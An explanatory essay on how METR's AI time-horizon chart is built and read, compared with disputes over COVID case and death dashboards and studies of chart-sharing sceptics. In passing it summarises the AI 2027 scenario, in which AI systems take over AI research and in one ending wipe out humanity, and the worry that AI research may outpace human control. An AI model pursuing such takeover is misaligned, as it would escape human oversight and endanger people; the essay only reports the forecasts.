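# Why the same AI capability charts support opposite conclusions, and what the COVID chart disputes show

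## How an AI capability chart is made, and who draws what from it

An AI capability chart shows how well AI systems perform on some measure, usually plotted against their release dates. Governments, companies and researchers use these charts to judge how fast the technology is improving and how urgently to respond. People who want opposite policies often cite the same chart. In 2020 and 2021, supporters and opponents of COVID-19 lockdowns and mask rules likewise argued from the same official figures.

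The best-known capability chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit laboratory that tests AI systems. It plots the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and the points have climbed steeply since 2019. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) praised that article as "particularly nuanced". In April, The Star's news feature *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likened the chart to a Rorschach test, in which each viewer sees something different in an inkblot.

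The alarmed reading appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. Its companion paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), extends METR's trend to estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. This method gave a median of 2027, which Lifland moved to 2029 a month later.

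Investors took the same trend as evidence of a boom. In its January 2026 post *2026*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital told founders that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. It extended METR's curve to project AI agents that do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a century of it by 2037.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the inference. In the post *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called some of the work behind the graph "terrific" but the attempt to predict future AI from it "misguided". Marcus took the same position a year later in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after a new model had scored higher on the chart.

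All of them were looking at the same points, and how METR makes those points explains a good deal of why the readings differ.

### From a benchmark score to a time horizon

Most capability charts start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right, and it means little to a reader who does not know the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of tasks. The model's average success rate was 100% on the easiest set, 58% on the middle one and 4% on the hardest.

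Scores also can't go above 100%, so the line on the chart flattens as models approach that limit, whether or not they are still improving. Researchers then have to build a harder benchmark, whose percentages can't be compared directly with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale that could cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2025.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model runs.

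The original version used 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 take from about a minute to thirty hours. In one that takes just under an hour, the programmer writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to work out the conversion rules from examples. The other seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every one of them.

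METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, because it gives slow attempts more weight. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

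These lengths have errors in opposite directions. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks people often succeeded less than half the time. The people who would have taken longest are therefore missing from the data, and the hard tasks probably look shorter than they are. But the hired professionals were new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the public page with the current chart, says that its times therefore probably overstate how long an expert already familiar with the work would need.

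METR then has AI models attempt the tasks. It connects each model to software that lets it run commands and edit files, and researchers call the combination an agent. In the 2025 paper, each agent tried each task about eight times; METR now makes six attempts. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent must reach a threshold that METR sets from human performance to succeed.

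By this stage METR has, for each agent, a long list of tasks with a human time and a success rate. Agents usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, with a ragged middle. METR summarises the pattern by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fit estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a very high β would succeed at nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none longer than it.

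Finally, METR makes the chart by plotting each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of statistical uncertainty) of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

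The researchers trust the slope of that line more than the height of any point on it. If the tasks are easy for AI systems relative to their length, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model, which raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope.

### A worked example

Consider, as an example, an agent with a horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula also requires the base of the logarithm, but the paper writes only "log". A later METR post, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, shows indirectly that the base is 2. It equates a slope of 0.25 with odds that change by a factor of 1.28 each time a task doubles in length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, each doubling must add exactly one to the logarithm, which happens only in base 2. (With natural logarithms the factor would be 1.19.) The same post gives 0.6 as the rough average slope on METR's tasks, so the example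 agent has a typical slope.

| Task length for a human | log₂(h/t) | Multiplied by β = 0.6 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.32 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 5 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 20 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This "five-hour" agent fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour, and it still finishes almost a quarter of those that take 20 hours. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6), whatever the starting length.

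The reported horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50% as the success rate. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is always about one fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Extended to 95%, the formula gives the same agent a horizon of about ten minutes, though that figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The same test results can therefore support a horizon of five hours, one hour or much less for one agent, depending on how much failure the user will accept.

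The published numbers for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, follow the pattern. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's shortform*, a thread by the forum user tdko, gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes and presents the two figures as evidence against the fastest of the *AI 2027* curves. With the average slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 28 minutes; the published pair corresponds to a slope of about 0.56. The agreement confirms that GPT-5 has an ordinary slope, but not that the logistic curve is the right shape, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. The three-minute gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the 80% figure, which has a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes according to tdko's thread.

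METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI system, and the fitted curve doesn't show the large differences between tasks of the same length.

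METR has since revised its horizon estimate for the same GPT-5 model. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, repaired or dropped some faulty ones, and moved the tests to different software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, an increase of 55%, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because recent models went up and old ones went down, the trend line since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. Most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were already wide. GPT-5's new interval is also wide, running from 117 to 480 minutes.

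The newest and highest points on the chart attract most of the attention, but they are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, only five have human times that were measured rather than estimated. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

### What a pandemic dashboard showed

During the pandemic, health departments ran dashboards, regularly updated public pages of charts and counts that typically showed new cases, tests, hospital admissions and deaths, often day by day. These dashboards are comparable to METR's chart in the ways that matter here. In both cases, most people on each side of the argument drew on figures from one recognised source, and the curve was steep enough that waiting for more data carried risks. The policies under debate, closing schools in one case and slowing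 or speeding up AI development in the other, also had serious drawbacks whichever way the curve turned out. But the dashboards counted events, however incompletely, whereas each point on METR's chart is an estimate from a fitted curve. Health departments also often belonged to the governments that imposed the restrictions, while METR has no power to impose anything.

### Where readers part

Two readers can disagree at any of several steps between the measurement and the policy, and the three readings of METR's chart do not all differ at the same step.

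Marcus objects to the first step, the choice of what to measure. He and Davis do not accept that human working time at a 50% success rate measures anything one could forecast from, so the steepness of the line hardly matters to them. People who thought COVID case counts mainly reflected the amount of testing were in the same position.

Even for readers who accept the quantity being measured, the choice of scale affects how its growth looks. METR's familiar straight line appears on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Kwa and colleagues also plot the data on a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal differences. On the linear chart, the models of the first few years lie almost flat along the bottom, and the growth seems to happen all at once at the end.

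Forecasters then extend the curve into the future. Sequoia used the seven-month doubling time and assumed that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes at the start of 2026. Four doublings turn that into an eight-hour day and take 28 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and gave close to even odds that the doublings would get faster. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post from their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes that critics accuse the group of relying too much on extending straight lines, and replies that such a line is "a great place for a forecast to start".

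Readers' conclusions also depend on how much they trust the source, and they may trust only part of what it publishes. Marcus and Davis found METR's technical report mostly responsible, but objected to the blog post and tweets announcing it, which they thought left out the report's careful qualifications.

The remaining difference is in values, meaning how good or bad readers think each outcome would be and which mistakes seem worth risking. Sequoia and the *AI 2027* group disagree about how fast the curve will rise, but both expect AI agents to take on projects that now occupy skilled people for months. Sequoia tells founders to build companies around those agents. The *AI 2027* group thinks that with the same agents, AI research may begin to move faster than humans can control.

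## What researchers found when they studied pandemic charts and the people who shared them

People argued over COVID figures largely in public on social media, so researchers could collect the charts and read what people wrote about them. One group at MIT, led by the doctoral student Crystal Lee, hypothesized at the outset that more charts would leave people better informed, according to BigDATAwire (2021). But the group's paper, *Viral Visualizations* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2021), found that opponents of masks and lockdowns were among the most prolific sharers of charts, and that their charts often looked as professional as a newspaper's.

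The researchers called these charts counter-visualizations, which they defined as visualizations "using orthodox methods to make unorthodox arguments". Typically, someone plots official figures in an ordinary way and argues from the result that the official restrictions are unjustified. One tweet from July 2020 showed Sweden's deaths per day from March onwards, with text saying that Sweden had no lockdowns and no masks. The chart was drawn correctly, but the author used a single country to conclude that masks and lockdowns had no benefit anywhere in the world.

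Lee and colleagues used "anti-mask" as shorthand for a range of views, including that the pandemic was exaggerated and that schools should reopen.

### Who shared which charts on Twitter

The Twitter part of the study started with more than 390 million tweets about the pandemic, posted between 21 January and 31 July 2020. The researchers kept those that contained words such as "chart", "map" or "dashboard", which left almost 500,000 tweets with over 41,000 images. An existing image-recognition model could classify only 30% of the images, so a computer grouped them by visual similarity, and two of the researchers checked and labelled the groups by hand. Line charts were the largest group, at 21% of the images.

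The researchers then mapped the users, linking two if one had mentioned, replied to, retweeted or quoted the other. They removed users with fewer than five links, ran an algorithm that finds clusters of users who interact mostly with one another, and named the six largest clusters after the accounts in them.

| Network | Users | Charts shared | Average engagement per chart | Retweets from inside the network | Verified users |
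|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics and media | 3,828 | 648 | 131 | 73.30% | 8.39% |
| US politics and right-wing media | 2,896 | 1,916 | 18 | 75.45% | 14.36% |
| British news media | 2,700 | 1,385 | 94 | 89.32% | 22.92% |
| Anti-mask | 2,596 | 1,799 | 65 | 82.17% | 10.56% |
| New York Times-centred | 1,885 | 1,119 | 41 | 58.29% | 12.33% |
| World Health Organization and health news | 1,484 | 1,474 | 34 | 70.97% | 8.94% |

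The anti-mask network shared 1,799 charts, the second-highest number of the six networks. It used the most line and area charts and the fewest memes and photographs. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant difference" between the kinds of charts the networks used, but they report no statistical test. They base the claim on looking at six scatter plots, one for each network, and it fits poorly with their finding that the anti-mask network used the most line and area charts. The plots do support a looser claim, that sceptics used the same familiar chart types as everyone else. Readers can infer little about the charts' content from this, since a line chart of cases and a line chart of deaths count as the same type.

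Some of the paper's numbers also contradict each other. In the table, 82.17% of the anti-mask network's retweets came from inside the network, but one passage of the text gives 88.97%. The text describes this network as the most likely to amplify its own members, but the British news network's share was higher than either figure. The text also says the anti-mask network had the highest share of verified users, while the table ranks it fourth of six. These discrepancies weaken the description of the network as unusually closed and prominent, but they don't change the chart counts.

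A bigger problem is that the algorithm puts people in the same network if they interact, whether or not they agree. It placed Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, in the anti-mask network because opponents of his restrictions kept addressing him. The same network included the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled testing data and which the sceptics mocked. Some of the 1,799 charts may therefore come from the people the sceptics were attacking.

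### What the Facebook groups argued about

Lee and colleagues followed five anti-mask Facebook groups from March to September 2020 to find out how people reasoned from the charts. Each group had between 10,000 and 300,000 followers. The researchers used a method they called "deep lurking," in which they read posts and comments, watched livestreams and took field notes without joining in, then sorted the material by theme.

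The groups took data seriously. One let members post only their own work, so that discussion would be based on the data alone. Lee told MIT News that she had watched livestreams in which people looked through Georgia's data portal and explained how to load the figures into Excel. Part of this work filled a gap, because some counties had no dashboard.

Many members wanted policy to be based on deaths instead of cases. The choice mattered most in summer 2020, when the two curves moved apart. They argued that more testing finds more cases, many of them in people without symptoms. One user complained that the authorities had "changed how we counted in the middle of the game". Others wanted random testing of the population, which they saw as the only way to learn the true infection rate.

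But members of the groups also disputed the death counts, arguing that doctors were recording people who died with COVID as people who died from it. Some also rejected excess deaths, the number of deaths above what is normal for the time of year, even though that measure doesn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. One user argued that the restrictions had caused the excess by isolating people and postponing medical care. Each objection can be checked and deserves an answer, but someone who accepts them all has no official count left that could show the pandemic to be severe. Lee and colleagues call some of these arguments "sleights of hand".

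Members also criticised each other's charts. When someone posted a bar chart of deaths by county, another user objected that small counties would look less affected even if their death rate was just as high, and suggested adjusting for population. The first user replied that "it is never biased to show data in its entirety". Others distrusted any calculation, even a rate per person, and preferred tables of raw counts.

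Users grew more suspicious of governments when data was missing. One user who could not find daily deaths on the Alabama health department's website wrote to ask for them and got no answer. In another state, the governor declined to name a bar where an outbreak had started, citing privacy and stigma, and a group turned the refusal into a slogan, "we have the data, but we won't give it to you". Members also distrusted drug companies, which they thought were inflating the figures to create demand for a vaccine, and pointed to the tobacco companies' record of manipulating science.

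At least one of these campaigns found a real fault in the data. In Texas, a coalition of mayors, school board members and city councillors investigated the state's statistics and found that a backlog of unaudited tests was distorting them. State officials then brought in a forensic data team. A councillor reported the discovery to one of the Facebook groups, which had more than 40,000 followers.

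### Whether better charts would have helped

Lee and colleagues conclude that better visualizations, data-literacy campaigns and more public data will not be enough to win over these groups, whose members could already find, read and make charts. According to the researchers, the groups disagreed with health officials about who is entitled to interpret the data. They saw science as a process anyone can carry out, and distrusted the institutions that claimed to speak for it.

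The evidence supports part of this. A lack of skill can't explain the views of people who downloaded a state's figures, plotted them and corrected one another's scales. But these were the active members of a group with 300,000 followers. Many of the others probably read far more than they posted, and the study didn't measure how well they understood charts.

The wider conclusion goes beyond what the researchers observed. They recorded what people shared and wrote, but did not measure whether any chart changed a belief or show anyone two versions of the same chart. An undecided reader might have responded to a clearer chart even if the group's administrators would not. Lee and colleagues also write that anti-maskers often understood the social side of scientific knowledge better than their opponents, and they accuse those opponents of naive faith in objective data. But the Facebook part of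 the study had no comparison group of mask supporters.

The researchers also take the public-health consensus as their baseline and call arguments against it "unorthodox". Yet some of the points they recorded were standard among experts. Epidemiologists knew that case counts depend on how many people get tested, and websites that published COVID charts often included a note about it. Lee later wrote, in *The scientific thinking behind COVID-19 skepticism*, that American testing had been "spotty and inefficient". The label "counter-visualization" therefore identifies whose conclusion a chart opposes, but not whether the chart's author is right. The Texans had a valid point about their state's data.

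People soon disagreed about the study, much as they had about the dashboards. PJ Media's *MIT Researchers Shocked to Find Anti-Mask Proponents Seek Data* (2021) presented the study as vindicating the sceptics. The blogger Briggs, in *Institutionalized Scientists Angry Amateurs Showing Them Up, Demand They Be Stopped*, also sided with the sceptics but attacked the researchers for treating the official view as certain.

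The surgeon David Gorski, a longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, objected from the other direction on the blog Science-Based Medicine. He was troubled that Lee and colleagues had not named the Facebook groups. He thought they had made it too easy for sceptics to quote them out of context, and had barely discussed the political donors who funded and organised some of the opposition to lockdowns. If those donors shaped what the groups posted, the groups' arguments are a poorer guide to how ordinary people reason from data. Gorski still called the paper a major contribution and agreed that the sceptics' problem was not a lack of information. He also conceded that their complaints about inconsistent data collection "weren't wrong, particularly early in the pandemic".

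### Faults in the charts and faults in the reasoning

If the charts were mostly well made, the problem must lie in what people concluded from them. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023), a University of Utah study, counted faults in both the charts and, unlike the MIT study, the arguments in the tweets that shared them. The Utah team started with 2.2 billion pandemic tweets from May 2020 to September 2021 and used random sampling and two machine-learning models to find tweets likely to contain charts. They checked 33,808 of these by hand, which left 9,958 tweets with relevant charts.

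Most of the tweets, 8,419, only reported figures. In the other 1,539, which the researchers call opinion tweets, the author used the chart to argue for something. "Alternative treatments" in the table below are mainly the drugs hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin.

| | Supports public-health measures | Opposes measures or denies the crisis | Promotes alternative treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion tweets | 517 | 954 | 68 |
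| With a design fault | 54 (10%) | 129 (14%) | 7 (10%) |
| With a reasoning error | 321 (62%) | 904 (95%) | 66 (97%) |
| With an "arbitrary threshold" | 8 (2%) | 445 (47%) | 0 |

Reasoning errors appeared in 1,291 of the opinion tweets, or 84%, while 190 had a design fault, such as a vertical axis that does not start at zero or two different scales on one chart. Design faults were just as common in the neutral tweets, at 12%, so people who argued from charts did not rely on them more than others did. Only ten tweets involved misreading the chart. In one, a mask supporter shared a chart of Kansas counties with and without mask mandates. The two lines had different scales, which made the counties with mandates appear to have fewer cases when they had more.

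The most common error was inferring a cause from a coincidence in time or a difference between places. One author marked the start of vaccination in Uruguay on a chart and blamed vaccination for the rise in cases that followed. Selective use of data was nearly as common, and Sweden was a frequent example.

Other people who shared charts ignored how the figures were produced. In August 2021 one compared Iceland, where most people were vaccinated, with Nigeria, where few were, and noted that Iceland had 119 times as many cases. Iceland was carrying out more than 200 times as many tests per person. Lisnic and colleagues count the comparison as an error by a vaccine sceptic, but the Facebook groups had made the same point against the health departments, that case counts depend on testing.

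Supporters of public-health measures also drew conclusions that their charts did not justify. One was right that vaccines work, but argued this from a chart showing only one death among 102,000 vaccinated people, without giving the death rate among the unvaccinated for comparison.

Judging which charts mislead was difficult. For *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, four people independently rated how deceptive 400 tweets were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.243, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The researchers noticed that the raters' own beliefs about the pandemic affected their ratings, so they switched to looking for specific reasoning errors in each tweet's text. One researcher coded the full sample alone, and the paper gives no agreement score for that coding.

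The "arbitrary threshold" category is the most open to dispute. It covers tweets whose writers set their own standard for what counts as serious, for instance by arguing that COVID was not a significant problem because it caused "only" one in 23 deaths in the UK. Of the 453 tweets in this category, 445 opposed public-health measures. But how many deaths justify closing a school depends partly on values. Someone who calls the same figure alarming also has a threshold, usually an unstated one, and so does a reader who finds a time horizon of a few hours on METR's chart too short to worry about.

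If the threshold category is left out, at least 838 of the 1,539 opinion tweets still contain another reasoning error, more than four times the number with a design fault, so the main finding holds. The gap between opponents and supporters of the measures is less certain. The error rate among opponents could be anywhere from 48% to 95%, depending on how many of their tweets in the threshold category also contained another error. Among supporters it would be about 61%.

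The two teams draw different lessons for chart design. Lisnic and colleagues call a chart "vulnerable" when it is accurate but leaves out context that a biased reader can fill in wrongly. Their example is a chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showing that most cases in a Massachusetts outbreak were among vaccinated people. Sceptics took it as evidence that vaccinated people were spreading the disease. But if 90% of a town is vaccinated and the vaccine halves the risk of infection, about 82% of cases will be among the vaccinated. The CDC warned about this in the text of its report, but Lisnic and colleagues would have put the share of vaccinated people on the chart itself.

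They did not test whether that would work, and their own examples are mixed. The material on Iceland and Nigeria already carried a note about limited testing, which the tweet's author disregarded. Other readers do notice such problems. *‘Yeah, this graph doesn't show that’* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024) found that tweets with misleading charts drew more replies pointing out fallacies and missing caveats than tweets with accurate ones. Lee and colleagues expect little from redesign because they think the underlying problem is distrust, though they too want scientists to communicate uncertainty more openly. They argue that the CDC damaged its credibility early in the pandemic by telling the public that masks were ineffective and then quickly reversing itself. Only experiments that show people different versions of a chart can establish how much the design matters.

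## Which quantity is put on the chart

The Facebook groups' preference for deaths over cases mattered in June and July 2020. For about a month, new cases in the United States rose while daily deaths kept falling, so the epidemic could appear to be growing on a chart of cases and fading on a chart of deaths.

### Cases and deaths in the summer of 2020

The COVID Tracking Project added up the figures that state health departments published each day. The seven-day average of new cases rose from roughly 21,000 a day in early June to about 67,000 in the second half of July. Deaths fell from about 900 a day at the start of June to a little over 500 in the first week of July.

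Supporters of reopening relied on deaths. Vice-President Mike Pence wrote in The Wall Street Journal in mid-June that talk of a second wave was overblown, and noted that deaths had dropped from 2,500 a day to under 750. On 6 July President Trump complained that the media refused to report a 39% fall in deaths. There were sensible reasons to prefer this measure. The country was testing far more people than in the spring, which raised the case count but had much less effect on the death count. Deaths are also the outcome people most want to prevent, and many of the newly infected were young adults, who rarely die of COVID.

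People who relied on cases replied that extra testing could not account for the rise. Between mid-June and late July, tests grew by about two-thirds while cases tripled, so the share of tests that were positive rose from about 5% to about 8%. They also expected deaths to rise later. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, warned on 7 July against taking comfort in the lower death rate.

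People who caught the virus typically developed symptoms after five or six days. Those who died usually did so about two weeks later, and their deaths took roughly another week to appear in the published count. A death was therefore reported about four weeks after infection, while a positive test was usually reported within two. In June, deaths lagged cases by even longer because the virus spread first among younger people and reached their older relatives later. The national death count also combined the Northeast, where deaths were falling as the spring wave ended, with states such as Arizona and Texas, where they were starting to rise.

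National deaths began rising in the second week of July, passed 1,000 a day by the end of the month and stayed around that level for most of August. The case chart had shown the right direction weeks earlier, but it was a poor guide to the size of the wave. In April, deaths had peaked above 2,000 a day, with around 30,000 recorded cases a day. The summer peak had twice as many recorded cases and about half as many deaths. Testing in the spring had missed most infections, so comparing the waves by recorded cases made the summer one look far too large relative to the spring one. Cases were more useful for seeing where the epidemic was heading, while deaths gave a better comparison of how bad each wave had been.

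### METR's November update and Naam's reply

In November 2026 two measures of AI capability diverged in a similar way. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

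METR also gave the models tasks that require judgement, and they did worse on these. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

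The technology writer Ramez Naam replied the next day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He credits METR with honest work and with trying to make its tasks more realistic, but he thinks its chart, and the forecasts people build on it, badly overstate what AI does in real jobs. His evidence is data that OpenAI and Google have released about the work AI agents do for the companies' own staff. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

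The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published two days before METR's update. In October, its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on requests from employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, so the gap itself is not in dispute.

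Its size is harder to determine. Naam compared OpenAI's data with a horizon he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not one that METR had published. The research group Epoch AI makes the ECI by combining many benchmarks into one score, which Naam converted into a METR-style horizon. For the strongest models as of 1 September, this gives 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio of 33 comes from a like-for-like comparison that uses the benchmark scores of the models OpenAI's staff actually had.

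Naam's 26.7 hours and METR's 27 hours are nearly equal, but Naam's figure is a reconstruction at 80% success and METR's is an estimate at 50%. On METR's earlier tasks, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for the new tasks, METR's 27 hours corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80%.

The table compares these figures. The two-hour figure for OpenAI at 50% is a rough estimate from a logistic curve drawn through Naam's 12 minutes at 80% and OpenAI's 46% for tasks of around three hours.

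| Success rate | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on OpenAI staff requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | about 2 hours | about 13 |
| 80% | about 5.5 hours | about 12 minutes | about 27 |

Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore consistent with a check that doesn't use the ECI, but 133 is not. The gap is also about twice as wide at 80% as at 50%. On OpenAI's staff requests, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but even short tasks fail fairly often. We would expect this if many failures came from missing context or an unclear request, which can make a ten-minute job fail as easily as a ten-hour one.

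OpenAI's data support Naam less on the speed of improvement. Going from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length corresponds to a doubling of the 50% horizon roughly every three to four months, depending on the slope of the curve, which is close to METR's 3.6 months. Naam found slow growth at 80% success, so both descriptions can be right. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

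### Why the two horizons measure different things

METR gives every model the same tasks and no human help. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) instead reports how often agents succeed at whatever OpenAI's researchers ask them to do. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the requests by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI leaves out cases the classifier could not judge. This could raise or lower the success rate, since an unclear outcome may be a failure that nobody pointed out or a result that the researcher used without comment.

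The mix of requests also changes. According to the same report, researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If people give an agent harder problems as it improves, its success rate can stay flat. People also stop asking for things that an agent always gets wrong, which raises the rate. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids both problems, but it contains only tasks that METR could package and score in advance.

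The two estimates may also count different people's time. When METR tried models on problems from its own code, the staff who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers, who did not know it. An hour on METR's scale may therefore be only a few minutes for an employee who knows the project. OpenAI does not specify how familiar its imagined person is with the code, but if the estimate assumes one of its own researchers, this difference alone could account for a large part of a 27-fold or 33-fold gap. That would not make the agents any more useful to OpenAI, but it would mean that people had misread METR's hours as the time an employee who knows the code would need.

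### The objections to Naam

Naam responded to three criticisms of his post and stands by his conclusion. He argues more generally that forecasters relied on benchmarks because they had nothing better, and that they should give benchmarks less weight now that companies publish data on real work.

One criticism is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from, and a test at Epoch AI gives this criticism some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the ECI, but Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks. Models with similar ECI scores can therefore differ considerably in practical ability, and a horizon calculated from the ECI has the same error. The test also supports Naam's main claim, since no model met the standard Epoch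 expects of an employee on any of the tasks.

Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which nobody outside the company can check. Naam says that he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders do have METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

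That assessment matters to the forecasts Naam attacks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that an AI system able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They name METR's assessment as their biggest single source. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the increase. The pace of research inside a company differs from the length of task an agent can finish. Naam's figures on staff requests make the forecast look less likely, because a company whose agents fail at many short jobs seems a long way from replacing its researchers. But they don't refute it directly, since they come from other companies and measure something else.

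The remaining criticism is that some requests fail because nobody could have done what the researcher asked, perhaps because the idea was wrong or the data didn't exist. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope typical of METR's tasks, a 94% horizon is about 25 times shorter than a 50% horizon, while an 80% horizon is five times shorter. Impossible requests at that rate could therefore shrink OpenAI's 80% horizon by a factor of five without the agents being any worse. The true share is unknown. The reason a request failed matters little to a manager who has to check the results, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the 12 minutes as a measure of what AI can do.

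### Messy tasks

METR's critics had made the central point well before OpenAI published any data. In early 2026 the writer Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks behind the chart were too tidy. METR's 2025 paper had already listed ways they differed from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, one mistake seldom ruins an attempt, resources are rarely scarce, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. The researchers turned these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score the tasks that take a person a minute or more. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result.

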